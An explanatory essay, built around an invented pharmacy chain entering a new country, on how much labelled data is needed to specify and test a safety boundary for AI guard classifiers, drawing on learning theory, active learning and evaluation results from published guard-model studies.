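# How little labelled data is needed to specify a safety boundary in a new context

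## What a safety boundary is and what labels do for it

A safety boundary is the line between what an AI system should allow and what it should block or refuse in a given context. People who run such systems can specify the boundary by writing a policy that describes it or by collecting labels. A label is a judgement that a particular example is allowed or not allowed. Most projects use both policies and labels. Deciding how many labels to pay for is difficult when a system enters a domain, country or community where nobody has labelled any examples yet.

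The software that enforces a safety boundary is often a guard model, a classifier that marks messages to or from an AI system as allowed or not. Developers usually ship it with one general definition of harm. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) argue that one definition cannot fit every context, because acceptable behaviour depends on an organisation's rules, what users expect and how much risk a task allows. In one of their examples, coworkers may share information for routine coordination but may not pass on a client's insurance details without a clear need to know.

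### Stating the line and showing it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the choice between words and examples in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A father who wants his son to behave properly in church can state a rule, that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering, or he can take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch. The boy who watches has to guess which parts to copy, including whether he must use the same hand or put his hat under the seat. He mostly guesses well because he already knows what adults care about on such occasions.

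A classifier that learns from labels is in the boy's position, often with less background knowledge. Traditionally, staff label thousands of examples according to a policy, but the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It has to infer the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common. If every forbidden example happens to name a drug and no allowed one does, "names a drug" fits the labels as well as the real rule does.

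The wording of a rule also leaves some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers cars and buses, but Hart asks whether it covers a child's electric toy car. He calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture". Whoever wrote the rule never weighed quiet against that child's pleasure, so deciding whether it covers the toy requires a fresh choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite. Labelling a hard case involves the same kind of choice.

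Some newer guard models take the written policy as an input next to the message, so a developer can change the boundary by editing text. But OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its policy-reading model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared a written policy with labelled examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. One prompt contained a policy of about 3,000 words, and the other contained ten past decisions for each kind of violation, plus ten safe posts. On randomly sampled posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A smaller model, Gemma 4, also scored similarly with both (0.52 and 0.47), but it drew the boundary differently. With the policy, it caught 67% of violations and 42% of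 its flags were right. With the examples, it caught 92% of violations, but only 31% of its flags were right.

### A pharmacy opens abroad

Take an invented pharmacy chain whose chat assistant has worked for years in its home country and now opens in a second one. There it receives 10,000 messages a day, and 1% of them ask for something that local policy forbids. That 1% is the prevalence, the share of real traffic that breaks the policy. At home, customers buy low-dose codeine tablets over the counter. In the new country they need a prescription, and the assistant must not help anyone get round that. Four messages arrive:

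- "Which of your branches will sell me codeine without a prescription?" This is a clear violation.
- "What time does the Station Road branch close on Sunday?" This is clearly fine.
- "My codeine prescription ran out. How do I get a new one today?" This is allowed.
- "My codeine prescription ran out. How do I get more without a new one?" This is not allowed.

The last two form a boundary pair, meaning two nearly identical examples that fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The words they share can't account for the different labels, so the difference must come from the request to do without a prescription. The question about opening hours is a typical example, from a dense, ordinary region of the pool (the unlabelled messages the team chooses from when labelling). Labelling it tells the team very little about where the boundary lies.

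Language models can write boundary pairs. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, instructs a model to turn a forbidden request into a harmless one by changing what the writer asks for, while keeping most of the wording and context and using the region's idiom. Many synthetic training sets contain too few such harmless messages, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model. If a guard trained on one of these sets relies on keywords, it will turn away a customer who only wants to renew a prescription.

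A label depends on the policy as well as the example. The first codeine question breaks the rules in the new country but was harmless at home. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on identical posts with opposite labels under different policies, so that it could answer correctly only by following the policy it was given.

### Three jobs, three counts

The pharmacy's team needs labels to settle what its policy means, and to train and test the classifier. A number of labels that is more than enough for one purpose may be far too small for another.

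Suppose the draft policy forbids "improper access to prescription medicines", and a tourist asks whether a foreign prescription is valid. The team can find out whether the text settles this case by asking several people to judge it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) use this idea to score ambiguity in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. Each rater says whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it, since a text may do neither. The two answers are combined into one judgement between 0 and 1. If *x* is the average judgement across raters, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone gives the same firm answer and 1 when the average is one half. If 27 of 30 raters firmly say the case is permitted and three firmly say it is prohibited, the disagreement is 0.36. The policy's ambiguity is the mean disagreement over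 all cases.

In one of their datasets, the ranking of policies by ambiguity stabilised before all 60 cases and 30 raters were included. This took few cases but up to 1,800 judgements. The figure is a rough guide at best, because the raters were language models and the check shows only that the ranking is stable within one fixed set of cases and raters.

Chakrabarti and colleagues settled what a policy meant with less human reading. They drafted the policy, had a language model reword it without changing the sense, and ran an automatic labeller on the same posts under each wording. People read only the posts that were labelled differently, revised the policy, and repeated the cycle until the two sets of labels agreed on almost every post. Settling a policy's meaning requires enough hard cases to expose its unclear sentences, and even a thousand easy cases, such as questions about opening hours,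 would not expose them.

The number of labels needed for training depends heavily on the method. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of labelled examples in a model's prompt without changing the model. Prompt-tuning also leaves the model unchanged, but trains a short string of artificial input tokens (the units in which a model reads text). Fine-tuning adjusts the model's own parameters. A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes as it reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google uses probes against misuse of its Gemini models. A learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training labels, shows whether more labels still help. The choice of examples also matters. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people label next, typically those the current classifier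 is least certain about.

Testing requires labelled examples that weren't used in training, and headline figures tend not to count them. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) prompt-tuned a large model on 80 labelled examples. It scored 0.77 on a set of deliberately tricky offensive messages, against 0.67 for an older model trained on 24,000 examples. But they also used 500 labelled examples to choose the best version of each tuned prompt, and the dataset included 3,000 more for testing. A team that labels only 80 examples and trains on all of them may get a good classifier, but it will have no labelled examples left to test it.

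In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) randomly split experts' labels for unsafe advertisements at Google between fine-tuning and evaluation. They ended with about 400 labels for fine-tuning and 250 for evaluation on an easier task, and about 250 and 150 on a harder one. Fine-tuning and evaluation can also call for different labellers. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,653 training examples using votes from three language models, but relied on experts in finance, medicine and law for a test set of 2,275.

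The source of the test examples also matters. An out-of-domain test uses examples from a different source than the training examples. For the pharmacy, this would mean testing on real messages from the new country instead of ones the team invented at head office.

### How to read a guard's score

Here is one invented day at the new pharmacy.

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
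| Breaks the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the guard blocks, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it blocks, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are real violations, here 80 of 278, or 0.288. So even with a false-positive rate of 2%, about seven in ten blocked messages were acceptable. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.288 × 0.80 / (0.288 + 0.80), or 0.42.

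Accuracy would be a poor measure of this guard. It is right on 97.8% of messages, but a guard that blocked nothing would be right on 99%. Macro F1, which averages F1 over the classes, also overstates the guard's performance, because the acceptable class's score of 0.99 raises the average to 0.71.

Precision depends on prevalence. If half the messages in the test set were violations, the same guard's precision would rise from 0.29 to 0.98 with no change in recall or false-positive rate. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) describes a case in which 0.01% of queries are malicious and the false-positive rate is 1%. Even a guard that catches every malicious query would then block about a hundred legitimate queries for each malicious one. Bluesky's own moderation system instead misses most violations. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of random posts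 unsafe. Every post the system flagged was a real violation, but it caught only 12% of them, for an F1 of 0.22.

All these measures depend on someone knowing the right answer. When even experts disagree, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

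### What changes when the context changes

Guard models assume that future inputs will resemble the ones they were calibrated on, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states. In the pharmacy, this assumption fails from the first day. How the classifier fails, and how useful the old labels remain, depends on whether the topic, the language, the norm or the kind of user has changed.

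When the topic changes, the old labels remain correct but do not cover the new vocabulary, so the guard misses violations. Choi and colleagues give the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for ways to hide risk, which a general guard may not recognise. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* reports that, on test queries to financial assistants, four general guards were usually right when they flagged a query (precision 0.88 to 0.95) but missed most violations (recall 0.07 to 0.22). Adding the missing categories to the prompt raised one guard's recall from 0.10 to 0.35, but that guard then flagged a third of ordinary business queries.

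Changing the language doesn't change the rule, but it makes guards worse at recognizing what the rule covers. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested 20 guards and found them consistently weaker in Southeast Asian languages than in English. Local names and places had little effect on performance as long as the intent was clear. In one comparison in *CultureGuard* (2025), a guard scored 75 in English and 20 in Japanese. The pharmacy can still use its old judgements in the new language if they are translated well.

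A change of norm is harder to handle, because the guard may interpret a message correctly and still apply the wrong country's rule. Some old labels are now false, and adding more of them would make the guard less accurate. The language of a message is a poor guide to which norm applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 questions about public rules that didn't name a country. When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of replies to English questions and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions. A customer who writes to the pharmacy in English may therefore get an answer based on another country's rules.

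When the kind of user changes, the message alone may no longer be enough to decide the label. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers separate written policies for teenagers, including one on age-restricted goods. Health advice raises the same problem among adults. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives its evaluator a user profile that the AI system did not have. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real conversations from four countries in the Global South. It scores the same reply once without the user's circumstances and once with them, and lets the evaluator deduct a point when the user is highly vulnerable. If the pharmacy's labellers see only the message, they will give the same label to a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller whether it comes from a healthy adult or someone with liver disease.

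## Estimating in advance how many labels are needed

Before labelling anything, the pharmacy's team can use learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a learner needs, to get a first estimate of the number of labels. The estimate depends mostly on how many rules could still be the right one and how much error the team will accept.

### Counting the candidate rules

Suppose the draft policy leaves 20 yes-or-no questions open, such as whether a foreign prescription counts. Each combination of answers gives a different rule for sorting messages, so there are 2^20, or about a million, candidate rules. Call this set H, and assume it contains the true safety boundary. The team draws messages at random from real traffic, labels them without mistakes and picks any rule that fits every label. A rule's error is the share of traffic on which it differs from the true boundary. The team wants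 an error below ε and accepts a small probability δ that an unlucky draw will leave it with a worse rule.

In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, gave a short proof of how many labels are enough. A rule with an error above ε gets each random message wrong with a probability of more than ε. It therefore fits all of *m* labels with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is itself less than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such bad rules, so the probability that even one of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives

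*m* = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With δ at 5%, the formula gives these numbers of random labels:

| Candidate rules | Error below 5% | Error below 1% | Error below 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2^20 | 337 | 1,686 | 16,859 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 990 | 9,903 |
| 10 | 106 | 530 | 5,298 |

The size of H affects the number of labels needed only through its logarithm. If the policy's authors settle ten of the 20 open questions, about 1,000 rules remain, and the requirement at 5% error falls from 337 labels to 198. Tightening the error limit from 5% to 1% has a much larger effect, multiplying the number of labels needed by five whatever the set of rules.

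A written policy reduces the number of labels needed by removing rules from H. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues for simplicity on this basis, since a simpler set of rules comes with better guarantees. Kun (2014), in *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning*, adds the condition that the learner can still find a rule in the smaller set that fits the data. If the people who wrote the policy misunderstood local law and excluded the true boundary, no number of labels will restore it to H.

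Pretraining rarely excludes a rule outright, but it makes some rules much more plausible than others. A small change to the proof accounts for this. Each rule gets a weight before the learner sees any labels, the weights add up to 1, and the learner picks the highest-weighted rule that fits the labels. If the true rule has weight *w*, at most 1/*w* rules can have a weight that high, so 1/*w* replaces |H|. A true rule with a weight of one in ten needs 106 labels at 5% error, even if H contains a million rules. If the model starts out with the wrong idea and gives the true rule a weight of one in a billion, it needs 474, whereas no number of labels would let it learn a rule that had been excluded.

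Many classifiers choose among infinitely many rules, because their parameters can take any value. Blumer and colleagues measure such a set by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible combination. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, since no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For a set with VC dimension *d*, a sufficient number of randomly drawn labelled examples is the larger of (4/ε) × log2(2/δ) and (8*d*/ε) × log2(13/ε).

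This formula has to hold for every possible distribution of examples, which makes it very cautious. One of the paper's examples is the concept of "medium build", a rectangle of heights and weights with a VC dimension of 4. With ε and δ both at 5%, someone using only the general formula would plan for 5,134 labels, but a proof specific to rectangles shows that 351 are enough. The paper also shows that no method can succeed on every distribution with fewer than 57, so the number needed for this simple concept is between 57 and 351.

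### What choosing the examples can save

Random labels are wasteful because most of them land far from the boundary. Suppose the new country limits how many painkiller tablets a customer may buy at once, and the team doesn't know the limit. The limit is a threshold on a line, and placing it with error ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels, or roughly 100 for an error of 1%.

Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) that binary search needs far fewer labels. The team collects about 100 unlabelled requests, sorts them by size and labels the middle one. If that purchase is allowed, so is every smaller one, and half the list needs no more labels. Each new label halves the remaining list, so about log2(1/ε) labels are enough, which is 7 in this case. A demonstration in MIT's lecture *Growing or Compressing Datasets* shows a similar gap, with about 6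 chosen labels compared with close to 100 random ones. Binary search reduces only the labelling, so the team still has to collect the 100 requests.

A pharmacist who already knows the limit can teach it with just two examples, called a boundary pair: the largest purchase that is allowed and the smallest that is not. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a set of rules as the number of examples a teacher needs to single out any rule in the set. The examples must work for every learner that considers only rules consistent with them, so the teacher and learner can't agree on a secret code.

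Most policy clauses are closer to a list of conditions than to a threshold. For example, a message might break the policy if it asks how to get a medicine, the medicine needs a prescription here, and the customer wants it without one. If *r* of *n* yes-or-no features matter in a rule of this "and" type, the teaching dimension is the smaller of *r* + 2 and *n* + 1. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* restates this result from Goldman and Kearns. With 50 features, the pharmacist can teach the clause in five examples. Two are forbidden messages that meet all three conditions and differ in every other feature. The other three are allowed messages, each of which fails a different condition but otherwise matches a forbidden message. A rule can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it, so there are about 3^50 rules of this type. For that many rules, the counting formula gives about 1,160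 random labels, which guarantee only an error below 5%.

Five examples are enough only if the learner considers nothing but "and" rules over those 50 features, and a language model isn't limited in that way. Some sets of rules are also hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a set that contains one rule allowing everything and, for each possible example, a rule that forbids only that example. Its VC dimension is 1, so by that measure it is about as simple as a set can be. If the examples are 1,000 products, a teacher needs one label to show that a particular product is banned, but all 1,000 to show that none is.

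A team can also write its own examples instead of picking them from the pool. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the boundary is a straight line in a plane. In the worst case, the examples in the pool lie along a curve, and a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The learner then has to check them one by one, which takes about 1/ε labels. If it can also ask about points away from the curve, it can use something like binary search and needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. Researchers have long regarded this approach as impractical because a machine's invented examples can be too unnatural for people to judge. Language models weaken that objection because they can write fluent boundary pairs. But writing examples doesn't help with every rule. If the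 forbidden region is a short interval that could lie anywhere on a line, the learner still needs about 1/ε labels.

### Finding rare violations

The pharmacy's problem resembles finding the short hidden interval, because violations are rare. If 1% of messages are violations, the probability that *m* random messages include none is 0.99^m, so the team must label about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the violations fall into ten equally common kinds, each making up 0.1% of traffic, the team must label about 5,300 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing every kind.

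Dasgupta proved that carefully choosing which messages to label can't always avoid the need for this many labels. Suppose the traffic is divided into 100 equally common topics, and the policy forbids either one of them or none. Labelling a message about opening hours as allowed rules out a ban on that topic but not on any of the other 99. Even if the team knows that exactly one topic is forbidden, it has to check about half of them for an even chance of finding it, and collecting more unlabelled messages doesn't reduce that number.

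Once the team finds a violation, the search speeds up. Dasgupta's method for such problems labels at random until it has an example from each class, then uses binary search to find the edges. The random stage takes about 1/p labels, where p is the share of the rarer class, and the binary search adds only about log(1/ε). At 1% prevalence, the random stage takes about 100 labels, which is nearly all of the labelling.

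The disagreement coefficient measures how far a problem is from the easy case of the threshold. *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) uses it to bound the number of labels that one active-learning algorithm requests. For a given share *r* of traffic, the nearby rules are those that differ from the true rule on at most that share. The share of traffic on which at least two of them disagree, divided by *r*, gives a ratio, and the coefficient is the largest value this ratio can reach as *r* varies. For a threshold it is 2, because the nearby rules disagree only in a narrow band around the true limit. For a forbidden interval that covers 1% of traffic it is 100, because as soon as *r* passes 1%, the nearby rules include tiny intervals anywhere on the line and so disagree about all of the traffic.

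With perfect labels, a learner can request a label whenever two rules that fit all the labels so far disagree about a message. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, 2008) explains that the number of labels this learner needs is at most about the disagreement coefficient times the VC dimension, times some logarithmic factors. The paper's own contribution is to separate finding a good rule from proving that it is good. If the policy forbids nothing, a learner that begins with "allow everything" is right before it has seen any labels, but to confirm this it still has to check about 1/ε places where there could be a small forbidden region. A team may therefore have a good guard long before it can show that the guard is good.

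Letting the learner write its own messages doesn't remove the need to search for rare examples either. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear rules in *d* dimensions over data with a bell-shaped distribution, where the rarer class makes up a share *p* of the data. Its algorithm can ask about any point, but still needs about 1/*p* or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller, plus *d* times a power of log(1/ε). If the labels are perfect, the learner can shorten the search by asking about points so extreme that they almost certainly include some from the rare class, but a tiny amount of label noise makes those answers worthless.

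An expert who can write down a forbidden message from memory is teaching the learner, so nobody has to search for that example. Searching is still needed for violations that nobody on the team has thought of. Broader questions can also reduce the search. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) lets the learner ask whether every example in a whole region has the same label, for instance whether all questions about opening hours are allowed. This takes far fewer questions than labelling single messages, though the questions may be more complicated. A clause in a written policy provides much the same information as the answer to such a question.

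### Wrong and disputed labels

Binary search relies on every answer being right. If each of seven answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 48%, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the list. Random mistakes are fairly easy to correct, because the team can ask several people and take the majority answer. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) reports that ordinary active learning needs only modestly more labels with noise than without it, as long as each answer is reliably more likely to be right than wrong. Richer kinds of question lose most of their advantage under the same noise.

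Disputes about the policy add more to the number of labels needed. If experts read the policy differently, or it has exceptions that no candidate rule captures, even the best rule in H disagrees with some share ν of the labels. Here ε now stands for the extra error the team will accept on top of ν. Liwei Wang (2011) cites a proof by Kääriäinen that, on some problems, any active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. With ν at 10%, this expression is 4 for an extra error of 5%, 100 for 1% and 400 for 0.5%. The proof leaves out constant factors, so these values are relative and not label counts. Halving the extra error quadruples the number of labels needed, whereas in a noiseless binary search it takes one more label.

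Choosing which examples to label still helps under these conditions. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) that the main term in the label count is always smaller than when examples are picked at random, by a factor proportional to ν. If the best rule disagrees with 10% of labels, the main term shrinks to roughly a tenth of what random selection requires. The saving is smaller where experts disagree more. A team that clarifies an ambiguous policy before buying labels will therefore need fewer of them and save a larger share by choosing examples carefully.

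### Why overall error is the wrong target

The estimate of 337 labels for a million rules has a serious flaw when applied to the pharmacy. It guarantees only that the guard misclassifies less than 5% of all messages, and when 1% of messages are violations, a guard that blocks nothing already meets that limit. A random sample of 337 messages contains three or four violations on average, and has a 3% chance of containing none.

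If the team wants to catch at least 90% of violations, it can miss at most a tenth of them, or 0.1% of traffic. The overall error limit therefore has to be 0.1%, which raises the number of labels needed from 337 to 16,859.

Setting a separate limit for each class is clearer. Blumer and colleagues mention a version of the theory in which the learner draws examples of the two classes from separate sources, and the counting proof extends easily to this version. With a million candidate rules and the 5% risk of failure split evenly between the classes, 176 random violations are enough to keep the share of missed violations below 10%, and 878 acceptable messages are enough to keep the false-positive rate below 2%. The total is 1,054 labels, but finding 176 violations by random labelling means labelling about 17,600 messages.

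Most of the effort goes into finding violations, so the team will want quicker methods, such as keyword searches or customer complaints. The guarantee then covers only the kinds of violations those methods find. If the keyword list contains "codeine" but not the local slang for it, the 176 examples will contain no slang, and the team can't tell from the formula that anything is missing.

### What the bounds can tell a team with a large pretrained model

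Nobody can list the rules that a large pretrained model might learn, or say how strongly its pretraining favours each one, so the team cannot put a value of |H| into the formula. Counting parameters instead gives estimates that are far too large to be useful. A linear rule over *n* numbers has a VC dimension of *n* + 1. For a probe that reads 4,096 activations, Blumer and colleagues' general formula gives 5.3 million labels at 5% error, and their lower bound for the least favourable distribution is about 3,300. Tuned prompts also have many adjustable numbers, yet Mozes and colleagues got good results with 80 training labels.

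The theorems are correct, but they cover the worst possible data, whereas pretraining tends to place similar messages close together. Researchers still disagree about why large models generalise as well as they do, and *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* treats this "generalization puzzle" as a modern form of the philosophical problem of induction.

A team with few labels may do better to use some of the first ones on typical examples, although the threshold example suggests using them all close to the boundary. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed which examples to keep from a larger training set for a simple linear classifier. With plenty of data, it was best to keep the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary. With little data, it was better to keep the easiest examples, and keeping only the hardest did worse than keeping a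 random selection. They found the same reversal when they trained an image-recognition network. Their explanation is that easy examples convey the rough shape of the rule, which a learner needs before fine detail is useful. The threshold example doesn't show this because the only thing to learn about a threshold on a line is its position.

The estimate of how many messages the team must search to find a violation carries over best, because it doesn't depend on H. If 1% of messages are violations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whatever the model. A pretrained model can help the team avoid sampling at random. The MIT lecture describes a method that searches only the nearest neighbours of already labelled examples in the model's internal representation, where rare concepts often form clusters. But the method needs a first violation to start from, so it finds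 more violations of a known kind. Finding a kind that nobody has seen yet still takes as many messages as random search.

The pharmacy's team can therefore estimate the size of the search before it labels anything, using a guess at the prevalence of the rarest kind of violation it cares about. A learning curve measured on the team's own model will predict the number of training labels needed better than any of these formulas.

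## Starting from a written policy and adding the first labels

The pharmacy's team has a draft policy for the new country but no labelled messages. Its learning curve can still start at zero labels, because many current guard models take a policy as part of their input and can classify messages without labelled examples. How much the next five, 80 or 2,000 labels help depends on how well the model performs with the policy alone.

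### No labels: a guard that reads the policy

A policy-reading guard usually writes out some reasoning before giving a verdict. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard from the technology company Ant Group that can go through a policy one rule at a time. It summarises the message, marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then decides. The guard must name the broken rule if its verdict is "unsafe", and it may return "safe" only after checking every rule and finding no match.

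Suppose the pharmacy's policy has one rule on prescription medicines and another on staff privacy. A customer writes, "My codeine prescription ran out. How do I get more without a new one?" The guard should mark the medicines rule as hit and the privacy rule as not applicable. If the customer asks how to get a new prescription, the medicines rule is relevant but not hit, because the customer is asking for what the rule requires.

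Checking every rule in a long policy takes time. The guard in *LPG* (2026) instead follows three fixed steps. It identifies what the user actually wants, including requests hidden in role-play, then selects the policy items relevant to that request and assesses only those. Finally, it returns a short verdict with the numbers of any items the message breaks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests how well models apply a written policy without labelled examples. Each model is given several policies at once, and an input counts as correct only if the model matches the reference label on every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of inputs right and the smaller one 43.6%. The general models that OpenAI built them from got about 32%, and gpt-5-thinking, a far larger model, got 43.2%. OpenAI's internal guard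 did best, with 52.2%.

The guards are better than these figures suggest. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies came with each input, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a guard that was right 86% of the time on each policy would be right on all five only 47% of the time. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, the two guards reached F1 scores of about 0.79 and 0.80 with a short handwritten prompt as their policy.

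OpenAI still thinks it may be worth training a dedicated classifier on tens of thousands of good labels for complex risks. Reasoning also takes too much compute to apply to everything on a large platform, so OpenAI first uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content its internal reasoning guard examines.

Newer guards need less compute. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One trained a guard with about 4 billion parameters. They set aside 20 categories of input before writing any training policies, so that the test policies would be new to the guard. The table gives the macro F1 (%) on those test policies and the average time per example across all their tests.

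| Guard | Score on unseen policies | Seconds per example |
|---|---:|---:|
| DynaGuard 8B, without reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, without reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases only | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 88.8 | 3.9 |

A general model with no guard training scored highest. The comparison probably makes AdaGuard look slightly better than it is, because the same language-model pipeline produced both its training policies and the test policies.

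More reasoning didn't reliably help. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took almost eight times as long at high effort as at low effort, and scored nine points lower. Late in AdaGuard's training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the judgements where it was used, but turned a right verdict into a wrong one in about 17%.

The gains from reasoning came almost entirely from hard cases, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues identified by how often three models gave different verdicts. AdaGuard reached an F1 of 90.0 on easy cases and 63.5 on hard ones when scored on individual policies. A team with no labels can therefore expect the guard to handle easy cases, such as questions about opening hours, but to be less reliable near the boundary.

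### What the policy text has to contain

Before collecting labels, the team can improve the policy's wording. Majumdar and colleagues split Bluesky's policy into short definitions of each violation (242 words), the reasons behind the rules (1,574 words) and detailed rules on scope and exceptions (1,198 words). With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. The reasons also helped, though less consistently. For the pharmacy, a sentence stating that customers may ask how to renew a prescription is likely to help more than a page on why codeine is dangerous.

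Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two open-weight models, disagreed about some posts even when given the same full policy, often because they relied on different rules. For example, Gemma would cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, but they agreed poorly with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.27). The guard may have read the policy correctly in such cases, but someone still has to decide what the policy means, which is the first of the three uses for labels.

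A guard can also interpret a message correctly but fail to apply a policy that differs from the usual one. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, finds that recognising ordinary unsafe content and responding to a changed policy are different abilities. Larger general models were better at responding to changed policies, but size alone didn't eliminate the gap between the two abilities. Regulated goods were among the harder topics because they depend on fine details and precise exceptions, so a pharmacy's policy may be hard for a guard to apply.

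Even after training, Ant Group's guard was wrong about a quarter of the time in tests where the active rules changed from one example to the next. Its accuracy was 74%, up from 65% for the general model it was trained from. A high score on a standard safety benchmark would be weak evidence that the guard will enforce the pharmacy's unusual codeine rule.

### Four to sixteen examples

The easiest way to use the first labels is few-shot prompting, which needs no training, but more examples don't always help. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested an image guard on categories missing from its training data, such as gambling and cults, with zero to ten examples in the prompt. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved up to four examples and then got worse. They suggest that it began to focus on the examples at the expense of the new category as a whole. The number of examples made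 little difference to GPT-4o. Their 2-billion-parameter model did badly throughout because it kept defaulting to categories from its training data.

These four examples were text descriptions rather than labels in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues wrote them from the category's definition because images of a new kind of harm are hard to collect. Detailed, structured descriptions worked best for the 8-billion-parameter model. The result is closer to evidence that a fuller policy helps than evidence that four judged cases do, and it gives no reason to think four is the best number for another model.

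When a team has more examples than it wants to put in one prompt, it can retrieve a few that are relevant to each message. Yang, Tran and colleagues did this with 16 labelled images for each of 11 policies (176 in all) in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025). They turned each image into a "precedent", a short record of how a model had judged the image and why.

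To make a precedent, the model describes a human-labelled image, decides whether it breaks the policy and gives reasons. If the decision matches the label, the system saves the record in a database. If not, the model criticises its description, looks for details it missed, rewrites the description and tries again. For each new image, the system finds similar precedents and adds their policy and reasoning to the prompt.

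With only the policies and their definitions in the prompt, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.584. With precedents it scored 0.726. The improvement varied greatly between policies:

| Policy | Definitions only | With precedents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.787 | 0.768 |
| Hate | 0.475 | 0.510 |
| Spam | 0.290 | 0.659 |
| Illegal activity | 0.459 | 0.832 |
| Public and personal health | 0.273 | 0.743 |

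Examples helped most for health, where the model had done worst, and did not help for sexual content, where it already did well. Yang and colleagues observe that the gains were largest for policies outside the conventional idea of "unsafe". This fits the counting argument, in which a rule needs fewer labels if the learner already gives it a higher probability.

Part of the gain came from precedents helping GPT-4o work out which of the 11 policies applied. When the researchers tested one policy at a time, precedents raised its score only from 0.712 to 0.771. A pharmacy with a single short policy should expect the smaller improvement. Sixteen images per policy were a useful start, but performance kept rising with 160 and then 640.

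The Bluesky study seems to contradict this, because choosing the most similar past decisions gave worse results there than choosing typical ones. For the typical examples, Majumdar and colleagues used the ten posts closest to the average of each kind of violation. When they used the ten posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged too much, often as rude. This is probably because the similar posts were all violations, so the models were given a harmless post alongside only forbidden posts that resembled it. The image database also contained acceptable cases. If the pharmacy retrieves similar messages, it should also retrieve permitted ones, such as a customer's request to renew a prescription.

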